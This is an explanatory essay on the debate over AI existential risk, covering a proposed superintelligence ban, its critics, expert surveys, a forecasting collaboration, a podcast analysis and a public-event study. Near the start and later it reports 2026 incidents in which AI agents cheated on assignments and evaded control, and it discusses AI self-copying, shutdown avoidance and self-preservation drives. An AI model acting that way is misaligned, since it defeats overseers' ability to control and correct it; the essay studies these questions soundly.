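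The incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their AI systems, but weaker evidence that a future system would overthrow humanity, because agents that cheat on an assignment are not necessarily seeking power. To support the second claim, the sponsors also need an argument that more capable systems would have the means and a reason to take control. They quote some of the agents' most alarming messages, including "We should obey collective", but a few lines chosen from tens of thousands cannot show what most of the agents were doing.

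Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

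*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

### Objections to the bill, and the sponsors' answers

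The libertarian magazine Reason made the most detailed objections in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which focuses on the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. The bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these characteristics. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have.

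Reason also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, not for harm it had done, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The objection about existing systems is strong. Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans among the precursors, and a court that read this broadly might apply it to a program that bluffs at poker. The objection to punishing people before any harm occurs is weaker. The law already forbids people to build bombs at home, even if the bombs never go off, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to prosecute. The bill lacks a probability threshold, so "could lead to" might cover a one-in-a-million chance.

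Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. That answers the charge that he wants to ban AI altogether, but not the charge that the list covers current models. The sponsors have a better answer in their own announcement, which says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. They may want the bill to cover some current models, since they believe companies have already lost control of them. They would still have to tell companies how to remove the ability to do AI research without removing the ability to write software.

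In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. He said this should not go on unabated until people had better control, and thought some Republicans might agree. When asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the broader bill, which, according to Reason, never defines recursive self-improvement.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the government seek such agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. But the pause would come first, and American companies would stop even if the talks failed.

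Sanders's own evidence illustrates the difficulty. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office about an earlier proposal to halt the building of data centres, cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down. But their support was conditional. Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

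Competition can explain why companies race even when their leaders fear the result. Suppose two laboratories agree that building a certain system carries a 10% chance of disaster, and each is sure the other will build it. A laboratory that stops alone gives up the profit and leaves the danger at 10%. Both may therefore go ahead without misjudging the danger. A national law that binds both would solve this problem if they were in the same country, but not if they were in different countries.

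Some critics of the bill oppose its remedy without denying the danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

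### Testing both arguments

Neither side gives a probability for the danger it emphasises less. Thiel told an audience member in Miami that he was not a "p(doom)" rationalist, using slang for the chance of an AI catastrophe. He mentioned an AI that turns everyone into paperclips, but did not explain why this was unlikely. He did explain how the danger he fears more could arise, with frightened people accepting a tyrant who promises safety.

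Sanders and Casar describe how companies might lose control of AI, but their announcement doesn't discuss how officials might abuse their control of it. The department they propose could monitor advanced systems at every stage, approve or refuse new ones and supervise the destruction of any that broke the ban. A president normally chooses the head of a cabinet department and can dismiss them. If the bill had passed in September, that president would have been Donald Trump. The department would have a board of experts, but the board could only advise it. This doesn't prove that abuse is likely, but concern about companies losing control of powerful AI is also a reason to consider what would happen if voters lost control of the agency regulating it.

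Thiel's standards of proof are uneven too. He accepts a few precedents and a plausible story as grounds for fearing world government more than AI, although advocates of a ban can offer both as well. He also argues that people should worry more about world government because "no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, since the first few researchers may learn a lot with little work, but it does not make the danger more likely. By September 2026 it was also hard to call this danger neglected, because the president of the United States was telling the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

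To his credit, Thiel is also suspicious of his own side. He thinks that a force that resists tyranny can become tyrannical itself, and that the United States, which led the resistance to communism, is also a natural candidate to become the world state he fears. He does not want to end globalisation, but he would have trade treaties negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade, because they would examine the details.

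Neither Thiel nor Sanders is on record saying much about what would change his mind. Cowen asked Thiel which variables he would watch to estimate the chance that the West would "muddle through". Thiel said he did not think it was "a really empirical question", and that accepting Cowen's frame would concede half the argument. He was right to reject the argument that things will be fine because they always have been, but he did not offer another measure. He could have proposed watching whether agreements to control dangerous technologies tend to acquire powers that their members never granted. Inspectors have monitored nuclear materials around the world for decades without becoming a world government, which is some evidence against him.

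The sponsors say their temporary pause would end once the department has its rules and a process for reviewing models, but their permanent ban has no such condition. Sanders justifies the ban by saying that humanity cannot fully control these systems, yet the definition in the summary covers any system that matches human abilities broadly enough, whether or not people can control it. The ban would therefore remain even if researchers proved that they could control such a system. A clause requiring Congress to review the ban whenever the department found a reliable method of control would match the law more closely to Sanders's justification.

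Both men also have something to gain. Lichtenberg reports that Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies, and argues that these companies and Palantir benefit from light regulation. Thiel has also financed politicians on the right, including J. D. Vance.

The likely gains for Sanders and Casar are political. Axios says the proposal shows that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that Casar had earlier urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people against billionaires. The polls after Trump's hoax remark suggest that caution about AI is popular.

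The bill also suits views that Sanders already held. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* quotes him as saying that the richest people in the world are pushing AI to become richer and more powerful, and that this is "issue number one". That view gives Sanders a motive for solution attraction, and Thiel's long opposition to regulation gives him one for solution aversion. But nothing in either man's public statements shows that these motives led him to his view.

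### When a motive matters

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its source instead of by the evidence for it. Thiel's warnings about world government could be right despite his investments, as could Sanders's warnings about superintelligence despite his dislike of billionaires. Thiel came close to this mistake in Miami, when he raised the idea that effective altruists, whose movement includes many people worried about AI, are doing what the Chinese Communist Party wants. AI could be dangerous even if an American pause would benefit China.

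Lichtenberg largely avoids the fallacy. He calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", but adds that this does not make the theology insincere. His stronger complaint is that if people who want to regulate AI are the Antichrist's legionnaires, nobody can discuss with them in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

Interests do matter when people have to take someone's word for something. If an engineer says only that she has seen secret tests and that AI is terrifying, her listeners can't check, so they have to consider how likely she would be to say so if it were false. But anyone can read the bill and see whether it contains the words "could lead to", so Reason's politics are irrelevant to that point, even if a supporter of the bill would expect a libertarian magazine to dislike a new federal department.

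Bayes' rule shows how large the discount should be. The figures below are invented. In each row, a listener who puts p at 10% hears one person say that an AI catastrophe is coming.

| Speaker | Chance of saying so if it is true | Chance of saying so if it is false | Strength of the evidence | Listener's new p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Gains by saying it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
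| Loses by saying it | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

The strength of the evidence is the chance that the speaker would give the warning if it were true, divided by the chance that they would give it if it were false. A speaker's interests can lower this ratio to 1, which makes the testimony worthless and leaves p at 10%. But it is a mistake to lower p after hearing the warning unless the speaker is more likely to give it when it is false. People make this mistake when they become less worried about AI because a politician they distrust warns about it.

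A predictable statement carries little information, even if the speaker is sincere. Lichtenberg says Thiel has argued for 30 years that regulation is the main obstacle to technological progress, so he would probably oppose strict AI rules whether or not they were dangerous. Thiel's admission that fears about AI deserve attention is more informative because it doesn't help his case. Casar's enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs is more informative for the same reason.

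The number of employees who endorsed the bill, and the reasons they gave, matter much more than the fact that somebody did, because the sponsors had many employees to choose from. If each of 100 employees had only a 5% chance of endorsing the bill in a world where AI was harmless, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. An endorsement may therefore not belong in the last row, even though a ban could put the employee out of work. Warnings from company chiefs are harder to place, because calling AI dangerous may invite costly rules but also advertises how powerful the product is.

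Motives can't settle which side is more biased, because people who want faster progress have reason to play down AI's dangers and people who want a halt have reason to play down its benefits. Developers may face the stronger temptation, since their rewards are large and immediate while the danger is uncertain, perhaps distant, and shared with everyone else. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show how biased they are.

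Selection can also make a group look biased when none of its members are. Suppose five companies honestly estimate the risk of building a system at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, and each will build it only if its estimate is below 4%. Only the most optimistic company builds it. An observer might suspect that profit had distorted that company's judgment, although it just had the lowest of five honest estimates. If any one of five regulators could block a valuable project, the most pessimistic one would likewise determine the outcome, and the public might lose the benefits.

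### A libertarian case for restricting AI

People's political principles do not have to determine which danger they believe in. Thiel describes himself as mostly a libertarian, but libertarian principles can also support strict limits on AI companies.

The argument starts from the idea that people may not harm others without their consent. If a factory covers a neighbour's garden in lead dust, its owner should pay for the damage. Some damage would cost more than the owner could ever pay, so anyone who risks causing it should have to carry insurance. Otherwise the owner keeps the profits while the neighbours bear any losses the owner can't pay for.

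Ordinary insurance would not work for a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to claim, and an insurer could therefore sell the policy for almost nothing. An AI company would instead have to pay everyone it put at risk in advance. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and people would want an average of $1,000 each to accept that risk. With about 8 billion people in the world, the company would owe $8 trillion, more than it could afford, and would have to stop. If it reduced the risk to one in a million and people wanted $1 each, it would owe $8 billion, which the richest companies could afford. Companies would then have a strong incentive to make AI safer without any official having to ban anything.

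This would be very hard to put into practice, because somebody would have to estimate the risk, set the price and collect the money from companies in every country. A power able to do that might worry Thiel as much as a licensing agency would. A libertarian who accepts the argument may therefore support a halt enforced by governments as a last resort, since no worldwide system of insurance exists. They could share Thiel's distrust of the state and still want what Sanders wants, if they put p high enough.

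## Why AI experts and forecasters disagree about catastrophe

A voter who wants a figure for p, the chance of an AI catastrophe, will probably borrow one from an expert. But experts who know far more about AI than the voter does give figures across almost the whole range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, puts it below 1%. If a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, a measure that removes 40% of the risk would prevent 396 units on Yampolskiy's figure and fewer than 4 on LeCun's.

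Experts may disagree because they have different information or start from different premises. Some may also have reasons to want a particular answer.

### A survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

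Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers tended to follow one of two patterns. Respondents with the outlook Field calls "AI as controllable tool" tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those with the other outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

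These are patterns in the answers more than two camps. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated.

People's wishes also correlated with their beliefs. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built. This could be wishful thinking, but people following the decision rule would show the same pattern, since anyone who believes in a reliable off switch has less reason to wait.

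Field also asked about concepts from AI safety research. 63% of respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to seek other things, such as its own survival, because they help it reach that goal. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that concept fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

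Only about 25 people knew the concept of instrumental convergence fairly well, so the 15% is three or four of them. The group presumably also included the safety researchers, who nearly all rejected the statement. If so, leaving them out would raise the figure to a little over 20%. Across the whole sample, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

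### Ignorance or avoidance

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But a link between knowing little and worrying little has several possible causes. Suppose three engineers all say they are unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Ines works on image compression and has never come across it. Jonas once opened an article about it, thought uneasily of his shares in an AI company, and closed it. Kemal heard a summary, thought it was science fiction, and saw no reason to read further. Field's survey would record the same answer for all three, though only Jonas avoided the subject because of a financial interest.

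The causation could also be reversed. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, and they learn the vocabulary from that reading.

If ignorance keeps concern low, teaching people about the arguments should raise it. Field gave each respondent one of four passages at random: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and the experiment could detect only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches people little about a field.

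A sceptic could reverse Field's argument and say that the most concerned respondents may fear AI because they don't know how it works, since they knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. The evidence for this is as thin as the evidence for Field's version. One of the concepts they knew less about was Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, and learning about it seems unlikely to make anyone less worried about AI. Still, the two camps could both be partly right that their opponents lack relevant knowledge.

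An experiment could distinguish sceptics like Ines from sceptics like Jonas. Researchers would offer half the sceptics an optional explanation of instrumental convergence, and pay the other half to read it and pass a short quiz. Sceptics like Ines should become more worried once they understand the explanation, while those like Jonas should be unusually likely to skip it when reading is optional, especially if they have a lot of money in AI. The same experiment could test AI safety researchers who dismiss intervention risk, using an explanation of how regulators come to serve the companies they regulate.

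### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In spring 2023, researchers tried a much longer exchange of arguments in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It followed a 2022 forecasting tournament that had found large disagreements about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project, and the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, came out in 2024.

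The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group had nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and two experts on relevant subjects. The concerned group had 11 experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

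Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes* that would be settled by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute.

| Median in each group | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
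| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups barely converged, and many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. Under Bayes' rule, raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20% requires evidence that is about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. That is roughly equivalent to five independent results, each as strong as the trial that raised Anna's estimate from 10% to 25%.

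Ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because participants spent dozens of hours on the subject and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the result is weaker evidence about ordinary disagreements, since the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% might have been easier to persuade.

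### Why the cruxes explained so little

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected one of its top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

A hypothetical example shows why the figure is so low. Katya, who is concerned, thinks there is a 60% chance that testers will find such an AI system by 2030, while Leo, who is sceptical, thinks there is a 10% chance.

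| | Estimate of p now | If testers find it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katya | 20% | 22% | 17% |
| Leo | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.05% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 21.45 | 16.95 |

Each person's possible future estimates average out to their present one, as the standard rule requires. If the chance of the finding is 35%, midway between their two forecasts, the expected gap is about 18.5 points, only 1.4 points smaller than now. The finding would make Leo's estimate more than five times as high, but in percentage points that rise is tiny compared with Katya's figures, and the gap would grow. A sceptic can therefore learn a great deal from a crux without the gap closing much.

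The institute adds that a single question could hardly settle a disagreement this large, because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less. The groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about research on making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, and did not find theoretical arguments persuasive without them.

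They agreed much more about the distant future, as the last row of the earlier table shows. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result when introducing an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the researchers. Many sceptics even considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

But the long-range question covered major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the groups may have agreed partly because the question was broader. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times the sceptics' estimate of an existential catastrophe by then. So the sceptics must have expected most of the danger to come later, to be less severe, or both.

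Timing matters for policy even when people agree about the total risk. Someone who expects the danger in the 25th century rather than the 2040s can reasonably leave it to later generations, who will know more, and so may oppose a ban now without denying that AI could one day be catastrophic.

### Premises about how the world works

The groups also viewed history differently. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which made a sudden end to humanity unlikely. Concerned participants pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both patterns are real, but it isn't clear that either applies to a technology nobody has built before.

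The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. Arithmetic supports the sceptics, because an argument with six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, is only 26% likely to hold.

However, the answer depends on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires many things to happen. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the concerned group's account of its position began by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, its probability is about 26%. The calculation doesn't establish which group has to defend the long chain of steps.

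Another commenter suggested checking whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they like. Thiel's case against world government also has several steps, so it could serve as a test. People should count length against his argument as much as they count it against a long argument for a high probability of AI catastrophe.

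### What has happened since

These forecasts are more than three years old. No later round with the same 22 people appears to have been published, so it is unclear how many would still give the same figures. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Most of the project's questions will not have answers until 2030.

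A September 2025 follow-up partially checked the earlier tournament's forecasts. According to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry in the You On AI Field Guide, the follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that later occurred. The experts had also underestimated progress.

This weakens one reason for trusting the sceptics. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics, and the check suggests that their skill transferred poorly to AI. It also counts against the assumption that the world changes slowly, at least in AI. But it does not show that their estimates of the probability of catastrophe were too low. The sceptics in the later project already expected AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100, and they still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely.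 Faster progress would bring any danger forward, but it doesn't settle whether powerful AI systems will have goals that threaten people.

The incidents of 2026, such as the one involving OpenAI's agents, are more relevant to what the sceptics asked for. Real systems evaded control, though evading restrictions is not the same as surviving an attempted shutdown. Sceptics who said in 2023 that demonstrations would change their minds should now say whether these incidents count and, if not, what would. Concerned participants should also say what they would accept as good news.

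### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines people's stated reasons rather than numerical forecasts. It studies the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, on which scientists, executives and writers talk about AI for two or three hours at a time. The original version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes. The researchers published a larger analysis in September 2026.

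They used AI models to analyse the arguments. One model divided the transcripts by topic, and others summarised what each guest said about AI's risks. Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, adding any premises that a guest's argument needed but left unstated. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a clash that did not depend on an earlier one. A clash counted as the root if settling it would make the later disagreements disappear.

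The method sorts premises into five types: factual premises about the present or past, forecasts about what will happen, causal premises about what leads to what, definitional premises about what a term means, and moral premises about what is good or bad. The figures below are averages over 7,477 pairs of conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
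|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Factual | 39% | 19% |
| Moral | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | 5% | 4% |

Speakers mentioned facts most often but disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually, so engineers could add safeguards along the way, just as decades of adjustment made jet engines safe. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of serious errors forever while rewriting itself.

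Both men treated human extinction as unacceptable. The analysis traced their seven disagreements to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one, and whether the long record of people inventing defences against new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

This supports the view that experts differ in their premises more than in their values. But the method may underestimate moral disagreement. In the original analysis, speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unsaid, so the AI models had to supply them, and models tend to supply the obvious one, that extinction is bad. The researchers also cite earlier work in which AI models diagnosed conflicts nearly as well as people but attributed too many of them to beliefs about causes.

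The method also cannot rule out motivated reasoning. Truong and colleagues assume that speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. In Kunda's account, motivated reasoners also try to build a convincing case, and on a podcast about science that case will consist of facts and mechanisms. A guest who loves the technology could therefore give the same argument about jet engines as one who has studied it impartially.

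### How each side explains the other

Six pessimistic guests blamed slow safety work on complacency or denial. In Truong and colleagues' summary of this argument, people do not feel the danger because nothing terrible has happened yet, and researchers and institutions censor themselves or look away because the risk is unsettling.

One optimistic speaker had a matching theory about the pessimists, that prominent men in science talk of extinction because they are used to being the cleverest people around and are anxious that AI threatens that status. Another compared belief in an AI catastrophe to a new religion, and two blamed it on a century of stories about robot uprisings.

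Such explanations were rare among the 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk in the analysis, and most speakers argued about the technology itself. The theories are also too flexible to be much use. Denial predicts that a frightening risk will make people calm, while status anxiety predicts that a threat to their pride will make them afraid, so a critic can find a motive for any estimate after hearing it. To test the status theory, researchers would have to check whether scientists who care more about being clever give a higher probability of catastrophe than equally informed colleagues who care less.

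### Money, careers and friendships

Yampolskiy gave a more systematic account of scepticism in 2021, and Field used his classification to sort the survey's statements. Some objections are about priorities, such as the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about, and others are technical, such as the claim that people can just turn AI off. Yampolskiy's account also covers financial interest.

Financial interest should be listed separately from the objections, since a salary can at most help explain why someone finds an objection convincing. Treating financial interest as another objection invites the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. Yampolskiy is also a party to the dispute, and a sceptic could write an equally long classification of reasons for alarm.

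People who work on AI safety have a personal stake in their estimates. If one of them concluded that the probability of catastrophe was 0.1%, they would lose the main reason for their job, and friendships built around a shared mission might suffer. A commenter on the forecasting project argued that safety researchers are more tempted by motivated reasoning than superforecasters are, because safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster gives up little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

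Pride and career interests may incline safety researchers to believe that the risk is high, but they also want to live, which gives them a strong reason to hope they are wrong. Superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgment to protect, so they may hesitate to tell colleagues that the world could end.

The Forecasting Research Institute found one sign of social influence. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be group loyalty of the kind that Kahan studied. It could also be good sense, because new evidence that changes the minds of ten careful colleagues is probably strong. Group loyalty would be the more likely explanation if participants changed their views as much for a friend who gave no reasons as for an equally expert stranger who gave good ones.

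Some experts also have a stake in what people believe about q, the chance of tyranny that intervention adds. A lawyer paid by AI companies to fight licensing has an interest in people thinking q is high, while an official who expects to run the licensing agency has an interest in people thinking it is low.

### Do people in the industry worry less?

If money biases judgment, people who earn their living from AI should rate its dangers lower than outsiders do. Field's survey provides only weak evidence of this. The averages below use the five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement.

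| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

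Industry respondents were more inclined than academics to say the risks are overstated, but less inclined to think that AGI was remote, that an off switch would always work or that safety work wastes time. Judging from the reported percentages, only about 14 people from industry answered these questions, so the 0.3-point difference in the first row has a margin of error of about 0.7 points and could easily be due to chance. Some answers may also have changed as AI has advanced, particularly those about how far away AGI is.

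The podcast provides somewhat better evidence. The larger analysis by Truong and colleagues covered all the risks guests discussed. Compared with academics on the same broad topics, industry leaders had about 43% lower odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one, and technical staff had about 55% lower odds. Public figures and people in creative work were more pessimistic than academics.

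Company leaders who speak on popular podcasts are partly addressing customers and investors, so the difference might be more in what they say than in what they believe. Selection could also produce the difference, as in the example of the five companies, if people who think AI is likely to kill everyone refuse to work on it. People who work with the technology every day may also know something reassuring that academics don't.

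Neither study separates the companies that build the most powerful models from the rest of the industry. Staff at those companies may include both people who are unusually worried about AI risk and people who are unusually unworried. Some joined because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted to make it safer, and several endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban.

To separate the effect of money from selection, researchers need estimates from the same people under different stakes. Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares that become theirs, and sometimes saleable, on dates fixed years ahead. Those dates are unrelated to developments in AI, but an employee who sells has less to lose if the public becomes alarmed about AI. A researcher could ask employees to estimate the probability of catastrophe a month before they can sell and again a month after they have sold. If those who sold became more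 worried while colleagues still waiting for their shares did not, money had probably been lowering their estimates. Safety researchers could answer the same question before and after moving from a short grant to a permanent post that they would keep whatever they concluded.

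## What changes minds: an audience at Harvard and other tests

If people's values determined what they believe about AI, arguments would not change their minds. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views in eight weeks, and Field's reading passages had no clear effect on AI experts. The public may have less fixed opinions, and several studies have tried to change them.

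### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

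*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. This probability roughly corresponds to p in the decision rule, the chance of catastrophe without the measure. Attendees also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. The median probability rose from 50% to 70%.

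Those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, and they make the change look bigger than it was. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% went up and 7% went down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% would move about that much after seeing evidence 1.3 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. That is only a little stronger than the effect of wanting a message to be true, which moved Thaler's participants as much as evidence with a ratio of about 1.2 would.

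| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less, as we would expect if they had already taken the arguments into account. But in that case they should also have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. Perhaps the effect of such arguments fades, or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend an evening event on human extinction are already unusually worried. The drop in the experts' estimates comes from just two people.

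The audience was unusual. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked the same question in 2023. The study had no control group, and people answered straight after the event, when some may have felt they should sound more worried. Soares also had an interest in the result, as both the speaker and an author of the study.

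The survey had no question about intervention risk, so nobody knows whether attendees' estimates of q, the added chance of tyranny, also changed. The talk may have lowered them without mentioning tyranny, just as reports of high risk lower people's estimates of benefit. The change in p would have made little difference to policy. Even with Ben's high estimate of q, the measure in the earlier example is worth taking once p exceeds 12.5%, so someone whose estimate of p rose from 50% to 70% would have supported it both before and after the talk.

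By contrast, an earlier audience became less worried. In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, had two scientists argue that AI research poses an existential threat and two argue that it does not. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience began on the worried side. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reports that the sceptics gained 4% of the vote by the end. Kestin raised objections at Harvard, but no committed sceptic was there to press them. That might explain the different result, but the events also differed in their speakers, question and year, any of which might explain it too.

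### Trials with a control group

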